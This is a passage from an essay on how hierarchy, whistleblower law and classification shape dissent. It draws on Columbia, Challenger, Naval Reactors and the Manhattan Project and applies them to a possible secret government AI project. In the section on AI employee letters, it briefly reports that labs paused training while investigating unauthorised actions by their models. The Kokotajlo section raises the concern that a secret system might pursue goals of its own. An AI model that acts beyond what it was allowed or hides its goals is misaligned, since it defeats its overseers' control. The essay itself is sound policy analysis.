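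None of this amounts to military command. The Pentagon made demands about the use of a finished product, but it did not choose what Anthropic trained or whom it promoted. Anthropic refused the demands, stayed in business and won one of its two cases. Employees of Anthropic and its rivals publicly supported the company without losing security clearances or being charged.

The case suggests that the public court record mattered more as a protection than review within the Pentagon or notice to Congress. The Pentagon's own regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael, now one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, did it instead while he was negotiating the contract. Neither Hegseth nor the six congressional committees he notified stopped the designation for that reason. Lin could establish what had happened because the government filed its entire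 record, including the emails, on the public docket. Section 3252 allows the Pentagon to limit disclosure in such cases, and if the record had been secret, Anthropic might never have learned who wrote the assessment.

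## How a chain of command affects objection and dissent

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company with its own money and lawyers. Inside a chain of command, a refusal has to come from an individual, whose next posting may depend on the superior who hears it. A warning helps only if it reaches someone with the authority to act, and it can stop at any level on the way up.

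### An objection on its way up

One of the best-documented failures happened at NASA, a civilian agency with a strong hierarchy. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Senior managers soon heard about the strike. According to Spaceflight Now, the shuttle manager Wayne Hale telephoned Linda Ham, who chaired the team running the mission, and Ron Dittemore, head of the shuttle programme, before the formal report was ready.

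The engineers assessing the damage wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Ham asked which of her senior managers needed the pictures, found that none did, and cancelled the request. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it. He later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

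NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, and it ran an anonymous safety reporting system, but neither helped after foam struck the shuttle Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that managers had decided the foam was a maintenance issue long before any analysis began. They spent at least as much time checking that engineers had followed the proper channels as asking why anyone wanted images of the shuttle. The engineers' team was well led and had the right expertise, but the Board considered its lack of a direct connection to Linda Ham's Mission Management Team the main reason for the poor communication.

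A chain of command can also keep objections from reaching senior officials. The night before the shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in the cold. Their managers reversed the advice after NASA's booster officials challenged it, and the senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) discusses the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who counted "allegiance to hierarchy," production pressure and rule-following among the causes of the Challenger and Columbia disasters. Under these conditions, managers gradually came to treat warning signs as normal.

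In the armed forces, criminal law and the career system add to these pressures. A soldier who wilfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful order risks up to five years' confinement in peacetime. The officer who receives an objection often also writes the evaluation that decides the objector's promotion. Officers who repeatedly miss promotion generally have to leave, and they can't take their rank to a competitor.

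An officer's career can end over an objection even when the objection succeeds. In March 2020 Captain Brett Crozier, who commanded the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt, emailed other officers a letter pleading to take most of his crew ashore because COVID-19 was spreading on board. The letter reached the *San Francisco Chronicle*. The Navy moved thousands of sailors off the ship, but its acting secretary removed Crozier from command for sending the letter too widely.

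Some military rules make objecting easier. Pentagon policy requires personnel to report suspected war crimes, and federal ethics rules require employees to disclose waste, fraud, abuse and corruption. A duty to report gives a nervous subordinate a justification for speaking up, and a superior who suppresses the report may also be breaking a rule. AI company staff rarely have such a legal duty.

### Evidence on hierarchy and safety

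Himalayan mountaineering provides one of the few large datasets that link hierarchy to deaths. *Hierarchical Cultural Values Predict Success and Mortality in High-Stakes Teams* (Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky, 2015) analysed 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 expeditions. It used international surveys to measure how strongly people in each expedition's home country accept hierarchy. Expeditions from more hierarchical countries got more climbers to the summit but also had more deaths. Neither effect appeared among solo climbers, which suggests that group behaviour causes both.

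In a separate experiment, expert climbers from 27 countries said they would expect a hierarchical team to coordinate better, but to share less information and be less willing to speak up. This fits the idea that hierarchy helps a group pursue a goal but makes it slower to learn that the goal has become dangerous.

The study measured national values, though, not how any particular leader treated the team, and nobody recorded whether climbers who died had held back a warning. *The collective vs individual nature of mountaineering* lists age, experience and the number of sherpas among the many other things that affect the outcome. The main results held when Anicich and his colleagues controlled for characteristics of the expeditions and countries, but such controls can't rule out every difference between them. The finding is therefore only suggestive for a weapons laboratory.

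In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear forces to compare two theories of accidents. High reliability theory holds that good design, backup systems and a strong safety culture can prevent disasters almost entirely. Normal accident theory holds that complex organisations fail in ways nobody anticipates, and that backups can make this worse by adding complexity. Nuclear command should have favoured high reliability theory, since it had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, but Sagan found a series of near misses.

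During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence (probably a bear) and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors, believing war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

Sagan argued that the armed forces learned too little from accidents and close calls with nuclear weapons because units had reasons to hide their mistakes and investigators tended to blame people at the bottom. High reliability theorists counted military discipline as an advantage, but Sagan thought it also encouraged excessive loyalty and secrecy, so commanders heard less about flaws in their own systems. His critics could reply that no accidental nuclear detonation or war ever happened. That record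 is impressive, but a few decades is too short a period to tell how much of it was luck.

### What four people may lawfully do

An objector's legal position depends heavily on who employs them. The table compares an American soldier, a civilian employee of the Defense Department, a contractor's employee with a security clearance, and an employee of an AI company in California.

| | Soldier | Civilian defence employee | Cleared contractor | AI company employee |
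|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation | Not before the term of service ends; officers need permission | At any time | At any time | At any time |
| Refusing an unlawful order | A duty if the order is clearly criminal; a wrong judgement is itself a crime | Protected if obeying would break a law, rule or regulation | No military crime, but the job is at risk | Protected if taking part would break the law |
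| Protected disclosure | Inspectors general, law enforcement, the chain of command | Almost anyone, if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids it | Inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, responsible managers | State attorney general, federal authorities, responsible managers |
| Access to Congress | Protected | Protected, with limits on classified information | Protected, with limits on classified information | Clearest when Congress is holding an inquiry |
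| Speech to the press | No whistleblower protection | Protected on the same conditions as other disclosures | No protection under the contractor law | No protection under SB 53 |

A soldier's right to refuse unlawful orders gives little protection to most safety objections. Military courts presume that an order is lawful unless it plainly directs a crime, and an order to use an unreliable AI system would usually be lawful, however unwise. The South Korean soldiers who held back from enforcing martial law in December 2024 had orders that were far more obviously illegal.

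Even talking about this right has become risky. In November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other members of Congress reminded troops in a video that they can refuse illegal orders. Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings to reduce his retired rank, but a federal judge blocked the punishment in February 2026.

Under 10 U.S.C. § 1034, nobody may stop a service member from lawfully communicating with a member of Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. Service members who suffer reprisals for doing so can complain to an inspector general and ask a military board to correct their records, but courts have held that the law gives them no right to sue.

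Formally, civilian employees have the widest freedom to speak, including to journalists, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In a secret project, however, most of the relevant information would be classified, so they would have to use authorised channels such as the inspector general. Separate, weaker rules apply to employees of the NSA and other intelligence agencies. The administration has also been moving posts it considers policy-influencing into a category with less job protection.

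Researchers in a centralised project would probably work for contractors, as they did at Los Alamos. A contractor's employee can take a reprisal case to court if the inspector general rejects the complaint or takes too long, which a soldier cannot do. But the government customer can pressure the employer. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) investigated a complaint that a government employee had told the company Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services to take a worker off a contract. The worker had given information to a Navy investigation of that government employee.

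### California's SB 53

Employees of AI companies rely mainly on state law for protection. California has long protected employees who report suspected violations of law to the authorities or to a superior. SB 53, signed in September 2025, also protects reports of some dangers that involve no violation of law. It bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, according to the text on FindLaw.

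Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must update the person who made the report every month and inform their officers and directors every quarter, except any who are accused in the report. An employee who sues over punishment must show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Federal law gives civilian employees and contractors a similar advantage in court.

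The new protection is narrow. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", so an engineer who notices a problem by chance may not qualify. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The legal institute LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law excludes contractors, although laboratories often use them to test models, and caps fines for retaliation at $10,000. It also notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act when a reported danger breaks no law. Tech Policy Press also called the definitions and remedies inadequate.

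The catastrophic-risk provision's definitions, as given on FindLaw, exclude any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The provision would therefore not protect an employee who believed that a lawful military use of a model could kill thousands of people. If the government took over the laboratory, its staff would probably become contractors' employees or civil servants, and California would have little say over how the project treated them.

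### How often reprisal complaints succeed

Formal rights give workers little protection if complaints about reprisals usually fail. All three defence workers in the table can take such complaints to the Pentagon's inspector general, and *Reprisal Complaints*, guidance from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), directs contractors straight to that office. The Pentagon therefore investigates itself, though through an office with some legal independence.

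According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the office's whistleblower unit closed nine reprisal investigations between April and September 2025 and upheld the complaint in one, against the contractor Honeywell. It also closed four into whether someone had restricted a service member's communications, and upheld the complaint in two. In one of those two, an Air Force colonel had discouraged an Army major from contacting Congress. The investigators thought the colonel's rank and dismissive manner would have deterred a reasonable service member from continuing. They did not refer the case for prosecution, and action on their recommendations was still pending.

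These figures don't give a success rate for all complaints, because most never reach this stage. Whistleblower Network News reports that the Pentagon inspector general's office received 1,680 complaints of reprisal or restriction in the 2021 financial year and closed 1,676. The office completed 16 administrative investigations in the half-year to September 2025, including investigations of senior officials for other misconduct. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) gives 15 for the following half-year. Full investigations by the office are therefore rare, even allowing for the different years and for cases that the individual services investigate.

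Older records suggest that the office's handling of cases was part of the problem. According to the watchdog group POGO, the office dismissed around 70 per cent of the military reprisal complaints it handled in 2011 after only a preliminary inquiry. POGO's *Letter to Pentagon Watchdog To Address Internal Misconduct* reports that Congress's auditors later found that 43 per cent of the cases marked "fully investigated" in 2013 had not been. The office said at the time that it was improving its procedures.

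A major deciding whether to write to Congress will mostly notice that few complaints succeed. The low success rate doesn't prove that the investigators are biased, since some people complain after a deserved dismissal. The figures also leave out everyone who stayed silent.

### The Navy's reactor programme

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, is the best evidence that leaders in a chain of command can listen to objections. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board credited it with more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident and cited it as an example for NASA to follow.

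Managers at Naval Reactors had to look for disagreement. If nobody offered a minority opinion, management was responsible for examining the plan thoroughly and critically, so a manager couldn't treat silence as proof that it was sound. Staff also had several routes for reporting a problem, so one unsympathetic superior could not easily block it. After peer review, contractors put their recommendations in formal written reports, which could include awkward details that might have been left out of a slide presentation.

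The programme also gave technical authority over safety requirements, including the power to grant exceptions, to people who were not responsible for cost and schedule. At NASA, the shuttle programme controlled both engineering and safety, so an objector had to persuade the people whose schedule the objection would delay. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, which is long enough to have to deal with the consequences of a bad decision.

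The Board found similar arrangements elsewhere in the armed forces. Two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy set up the SUBSAFE safety programme, in which a separate organisation checks compliance and project managers can't relax requirements on their own. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, independently verifies that Air Force rockets are ready to launch. The Board gave a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for these rockets, against 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector, although differences in rockets and missions could explain part of the gap.

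Personality and politics also mattered at Naval Reactors. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for over three decades, was famously harsh, and he demanded frequent reports that brought bad news directly to him. The Navy twice passed him over for promotion in the early 1950s, which would have forced him to retire, but pressure from Congress saved his career. The programme's independence therefore rested partly on Congress, which the admirals did not command.

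The culture of the Navy's nuclear program has not always led people to report misconduct. In 2014 the Navy found that instructors at its nuclear training site in Charleston had been cheating on qualification exams for years, and it expelled at least 34 sailors. The Navy learned of the cheating after a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it.

Naval Reactors encourages disagreement about whether a reactor is safe, a question everyone on board has a personal interest in getting right. Engineers can usually settle such disagreements with measurements and established standards. The programme's record is much less informative about engineers who think the Navy shouldn't build the submarine at all. Many disputes about advanced AI involve both kinds of disagreement, because researchers lack agreed tests for whether a model is safe and also differ over whether anyone should be building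 it.

### Dissent inside the AI companies

AI companies have tried to silence critics without military involvement. OpenAI's exit agreements tied departing employees' equity to a promise never to criticise the company, and forbade them to reveal the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity at stake was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity provision, but the journalist Kelsey Piper then published company documents that contained it and bore his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

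In June 2024, 13 AI researchers, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (New York Post, 2024). The signers asked companies to drop bans on risk-related criticism, set up anonymous reporting and promise not to retaliate. They argued, in a passage quoted by The Hill, that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. All the signers still working at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests they did not feel safe signing openly.

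SB 53 met part of their demand fifteen months later. It prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from warning the authorities, but it doesn't stop a company from asking departing staff not to criticise it in public.

Employees organised on a much larger scale in July 2026 with a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A posted copy of the launch-day list has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

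The number of signatories is impressive, but many of them were agreeing with their bosses. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies. The letter shows that staff at rival laboratories can organise and publish a shared position on the pace of their own work, but it is weaker evidence that they can defy management. Even with this support from management, nearly a quarter of the signatories (267) stayed anonymous.

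The letter may have had some effect. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. Those actions were also strong reasons to pause, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed.

Employees can also leave a company and keep raising their objections. Daniel Ziegler signed the 2024 letter as a former OpenAI employee and the 2026 letter as an Anthropic employee. Jacob Coxon signed the 2026 letter while working at Anthropic, then resigned in September and publicly warned about the risks the companies were taking. A soldier with the same concerns could have written to Congress, but could not have quit until the military released them.

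## How classification limits who knows what

People can object only to what they know about. The AI staff who signed the letter of July 2026 could see what their own companies were building and could discuss their concerns with anyone. In a classified project, most people never learn the facts, and those who know them commit a crime if they tell an unauthorized person.

### How information becomes classified

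US officials classify most secret information under an executive order. An official with the authority to classify decides that disclosure would damage national security, then marks the document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how serious the damage would be. Anyone who reuses the material in a new document must carry over the marking. One decision can therefore determine the marking on thousands of documents that the first official never reads.

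A security clearance does not give its holder access to all classified information. President Clinton's 1995 order, quoted in the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*, set three conditions for access: the agency has found the person eligible, the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person "has a need-to-know the information". President Obama's 2009 replacement order kept all three. Compartmentalisation applies the need-to-know condition to a whole project, limiting each cleared person to the information needed for their own task.

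Atomic information has its own secrecy law. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as the first US statute to set up a programme for restricting information, and its 1954 successor as the only other. Under the Act, data on the design of nuclear weapons are secret as soon as anyone thinks of them, even a private citizen with no government contract. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had written without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

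AI has no such statute. The executive order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Under the order, officials could classify a laboratory's work on a Pentagon contract, but not research the company pays for itself. To go further, the government would need a new law, a contract covering much more of the laboratory's work, or a project of its own.

### Groves's compartments and the Los Alamos colloquium

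General Groves considered compartmentalisation the heart of the Manhattan Project's security. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he wrote that each person should know what their job required and nothing else. He thought the rule also made people more efficient by keeping them focused on their own work. More than 100,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making until they heard the news about Hiroshima.

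Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to relax the rule inside Los Alamos. Scientists there wore white badges that gave them access to nearly all the laboratory's technical work, and they discussed problems from every division at a weekly colloquium. Groves accepted this reluctantly but kept tight limits on what the scientists could discuss with other sites. The difference had some logic, because designing the bomb required physicists, chemists and explosives specialists to fit their work together, whereas an operator at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could turn a dial correctly without knowing why.

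Secrecy at Oak Ridge kept safety information from the people who needed it. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, described the problem in a 1975 lecture, "Los Alamos from Below". His colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving containers of uranium solution with no special precautions. The Army's people there knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and were sure they would never have that much in one place. They didn't know that water slows neutrons down, which lets a much smaller amount start a chain reaction. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain. Oppenheimer told him to say, if the Army objected, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff were fully informed. The plant's engineers then redesigned parts of it.

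Feynman also supervised young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, Feynman recalled, they began inventing better methods and working nights by choice. Their output rose from three problems in nine months to nine problems in three months. This account rests on one man's memory thirty years later. The group had also learned to run several problems at once, so telling them what the numbers meant can't account for the whole improvement.

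Groves could cite Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, in defense of strict compartments. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. Stricter compartments would have reduced what he could pass on about other people's work, but they would have done less to protect the implosion design that made the plutonium bomb possible, because he needed to know about implosion to do his job.

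### The chance that anyone objects

Suppose n people know about a dangerous plan and each independently objects with probability p. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 - p)^n, so the chance of at least one objection is 1 - (1 - p)^n, which grows as more people know. With p = 0.05, the chance of an objection is about 92% for 50 people and 34% for 8.

It is unrealistic to assume that colleagues decide independently whether to object, because they share a boss and a set of assumptions, and they know what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose instead that the atmosphere on the project is tolerant half the time, when each person objects with probability 0.10, and fearful the other half, when nobody does. The average is still 0.05, but the chance of at least one objection falls to about 50% for 50 people and 28% for 8. Informing more people now helps much less, since all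 50 stay silent when the atmosphere is fearful. Dependence can also encourage dissent, when one person's objection gives others the courage to join in.

The same formula also supports the security officer's case for informing fewer people. If each informed person has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, a leak is about five times as likely in a project with 50 informed people as in one with 8.

| People informed | At least one objection, independent | At least one objection, shared mood | At least one leak |
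|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 39% |
| 8 | 34% | 28% | 8% |

All these probabilities are invented. The calculation treats every objection as correct and every objector as equally expert, though eight specialists may notice more than fifty people chosen at random. It also holds p fixed, but compartments can reduce p to zero. At Oak Ridge, one group knew where the uranium was and another knew how water affects neutrons, and nobody could see the danger without knowing both.

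The largest gap in the public record is what happens after someone objects. In July 1945, about 70 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard. They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. Oppenheimer would not let the petition circulate at Los Alamos. It went through Army channels and never reached Truman, and when Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the Army classified it. The secrecy rules did not stop the scientists from objecting, but they kept the public from weighing the argument until years after the decision.

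Officials can also use their control over secrets to start a debate. In August 1945 the Army released the Smyth Report, a technical account of the Manhattan Project. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, Groves and Oppenheimer were among those who personally checked it for anything that might help someone build a bomb. The report gave the public enough physics to argue about atomic energy, though Groves decided how much to disclose.

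### Secrecy to avoid lawsuits

Officials who can withhold information for security reasons can also use that power to protect themselves. During and just after the war, doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it. In December 1946 the project's former deputy medical director recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because the declassification rules already allowed its contents. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over on 1 January 1947 and reclassified the report within three months.

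US officials wrote down their reasons for keeping human radiation experiments secret. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton asked in 1994 to investigate them, found that one official had called a paper the most dangerous he had reviewed because its "coldly scientific" presentation would upset the public and expose the government to "a devastating lawsuit". On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood made this concern the basis of a general policy. His memo, quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), asked officials to withhold and classify as Secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

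In the same month, the AEC's general manager required doctors experimenting on patients to expect that the treatment might help the patient, and required at least two doctors to certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. All 17 plutonium injections carried out before then met neither requirement. The AEC would declassify only experiments that met its standards, so a researcher's failure to obtain consent became a reason to keep the experiment secret. Plutonium safety procedures relied on data from the injections, but the public could not see the full report until 1971.

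Some AEC staff resisted. The declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory reported in July 1947 that the directors of its biology and health divisions saw no harm to the national interest in releasing the papers, but her inquiry changed nothing. The AEC said publicly that it limited secrecy to national security, so outsiders had no reason to suspect another rule. Its insurance and public-relations branches reviewed medical papers before release until at least April 1949.

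The evidence on officials' motives for classifying information is unusually clear, though it has limits. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments noted that some officials may have believed that losing public support for the Atomic Energy Commission would endanger national security. It also found very few cases after about 1950 in which the government classified the existence of radiation research on people. Presidents have restricted classification to security matters since 1951, and Obama's order forbids using it to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Such a rule is hard for outsiders to enforce because they generally need to see a document to show that an official classified it for the wrong reason.

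### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Secrecy can also delay the use of a harmless discovery. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and by the 1960s supplying keys had become a problem for the armed forces. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proved that the shared key was unnecessary in principle. The recipient could send out a number that anyone could see, even an eavesdropper. The sender would use it to scramble a message that only the recipient could unscramble.

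Ellis left the search for a practical method to better mathematicians. His paper *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* reports that his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out their product, N. The sender encrypts the message M as the remainder from dividing M^N by N. Anyone who knows P and Q can recover M easily, but an eavesdropper would have to factor N, which takes far too long if the primes are large. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, wrote up a different scheme two months later.

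GCHQ kept all of this secret while outside researchers made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and the following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman worked out the RSA algorithm, which is closely related to Cocks's method. GCHQ did not reveal that its work had come first until 1997, according to the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*.

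Ellis defended the secrecy. He argued that most scientists realise the value of their work by publishing it, but that a code is most valuable when opponents know least about it. He added that a closed community can be large enough to keep standards high. His argument is reasonable for the codes a military uses, but weaker for a general method that can remain secure even when everyone knows how it works.

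Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argued that GCHQ had found the mathematics of public-key cryptography without understanding its importance. Armies distribute keys down the chain of command to units that already trust one another, so their cryptographers had little reason to think about strangers doing business. Ellis began from the problem of distributing keys, so Schneier went too far in claiming that GCHQ did not see the invention as a solution to it. But Ellis's history does not mention digital signatures, which let a stranger check who sent a message and which Diffie and Hellman introduced along with their version of the idea.

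GCHQ's director later conceded part of the criticism in *Front doors and strong locks* (Hannigan, 2016), admitting that the agency was "not instinctively keen to share with academia". He credited the impact of public-key cryptography to open research combined with the companies building the internet. Cost also mattered, because the computing that public-key methods required was expensive in the early years. The public probably waited only a few years for the technology, because university researchers were free to work on the same problem and needed little equipment.

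A closed community can also miss errors. In the early 1990s the NSA designed the Clipper chip, which was meant to encrypt telephone calls while leaving the government a way to listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher who had been given a device to test, showed that users could defeat the listening feature by forging a 16-bit checksum, a short code that the chip used to confirm the feature was intact. The code has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try them until one worked.

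### Compulsory secrecy for inventions

Measuring the average harm from secrecy takes more than individual cases, and the best statistical evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office ordered some 11,200 patent applications into secrecy. An inventor who received an order could not disclose the invention, obtain a patent or appeal the order, and faced up to two years in prison for disobeying. Any one of the four agencies that reviewed applications could trigger an order, but all four had to agree to lift it, and officials tended to leave orders in place as a precaution. On 30 November 1945 the Patent Office cancelled nearly all the orders at once.

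Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, traced 6,353 of these inventions that later received patents. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945. Officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison with other patents would have been misleading. Because secrecy ended on a common date, an invention filed in 1940 could be secret for five years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Gross therefore measured how secret patents differed from other patents of the same type and year, then checked whether the difference changed over the war. He also compared them with 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy and left open.

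Gross measured how much later work built on each invention by counting the later patents that cited it. Among firms without a wartime research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely ever to be cited than those filed in 1940, after these adjustments. Patents that officials had reviewed and left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused it. The gap appeared in inventions filed three or four years later and then faded. He concluded that secrecy had prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but had not caused people to forget the ideas permanently.

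Firms that had a large share of their wartime applications made secret by the orders were also less likely to patent in the same fields afterwards, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government research contracts accounted for most of the effect. Gross can't be sure whether firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents, though he thinks the concentration among small firms suggests they did less research.

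Patents held by wartime research contractors showed no loss of later citations. This may be because contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted suppliers and developers. If so, a closed network can keep building on its own discoveries, and secrecy mostly harms people outside it.

The secrecy orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became markedly more common in books and in other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended. Gross's evidence is limited because the Patent Office did not print citations until 1947 and a wartime economy differs from a peacetime one. It still supports both sides of the argument, since it suggests that compulsory secrecy protected the technology and slowed the work that would have followed from it.

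Congress made the power to keep inventions secret permanent in 1951, but added annual review and a right of appeal. The Patent Office now uses the power sparingly, with 1,171 new secrecy orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, compared with about one application in 25 during the war.

### Open basic research

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build weapons. In August 1982, after the Pentagon objected, authors withdrew about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego. The National Academy of Sciences had already asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. The panel published *Scientific Communication and National Security* that autumn.

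Corson's panel accepted that the Soviet Union was obtaining a great deal of American technology, but found that open university research accounted for very little of the loss. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless a technology met all four of these conditions:

- it is developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application;
- it has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques;
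- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries that protect it as well.

President Reagan adopted the panel's general approach in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should use classification where national security requires control. Officials therefore have to openly declare a subject secret, and cannot press a university to withhold unclassified results unless a statute allows it. NSDD-189 is a presidential policy, so a president can withdraw it without asking Congress.

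Frontier AI fits the first condition well. It plausibly meets the second, because training methods resemble production techniques, and the third, with China in place of the Soviet Union. The fourth is doubtful, because Chinese laboratories build strong models themselves and publish the weights of many. By Corson's standard, the case for restricting university AI research is weak unless American researchers have something China lacks.

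Neither document protects the companies' work from secrecy. NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and it excludes proprietary research and industrial development. Training methods that a company keeps to itself therefore do not qualify.

### The argument over secret AGI training

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused OpenAI's exit agreement, argued for openness in the development of artificial general intelligence in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expected that a leading developer would keep its strongest system to itself for a time, and that only some employees and perhaps a few officials would know about it.

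Kokotajlo argued that this secrecy would be dangerous for two reasons. First, only a small, isolated group, prone to groupthink, would be able to look for signs that the system was pursuing goals of its own, while most of the world's experts on the problem would not know there was anything to check. The 8-against-50 calculation covers part of this point. Second, a few people would command an extremely powerful system before courts, legislators or the public could respond. This second danger would remain even if every insider were brilliant and outspoken.

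Leopold Aschenbrenner took nearly the opposite view in *Situational Awareness*. He wanted laboratories to protect both their model weights and their "algorithmic secrets", the training ideas that let them get more from the same hardware. He thought these secrets could help a rival as much as ten times the computing power. On this view, openness helps thieves and also shrinks the lead that a developer could give up to be more careful. Nick Bostrom had similarly warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that sharing methods could tighten a race and lead developers to cut back on precautions.

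The two sides are partly arguing about different information. Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed in *Time* in October 2024 that companies disclose new capabilities, the goals they train their models to follow, and their reasons for thinking a system is safe. They also proposed that companies protect whistleblowers. A company could do this without publishing its weights or training methods. Bostrom likewise judged openness about safety techniques and goals more favourably than openness about capabilities.

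Some information is useful to both critics and rivals. Making a convincing safety argument may require describing how the model works, and competitors who learned that a system can automate AI research would know that the goal is within reach. The disagreement is over how much a rival gains from such hints and how many mistakes outsiders would catch. Nobody has measured either for frontier AI, but Gross's study suggests that both are probably greater than zero.

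Companies already keep a lot secret. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, studied internal deployment, which means making an AI system available only inside the organisation that developed it. They concluded that the practice appeared to be ungoverned and that outsiders knew very little about it. They also expected companies to keep more of their best systems in-house, because a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more as a tool than as a product. Anthropic partly did this when it initially restricted Mythos to officials and selected partners, although it did announce that the model existed.

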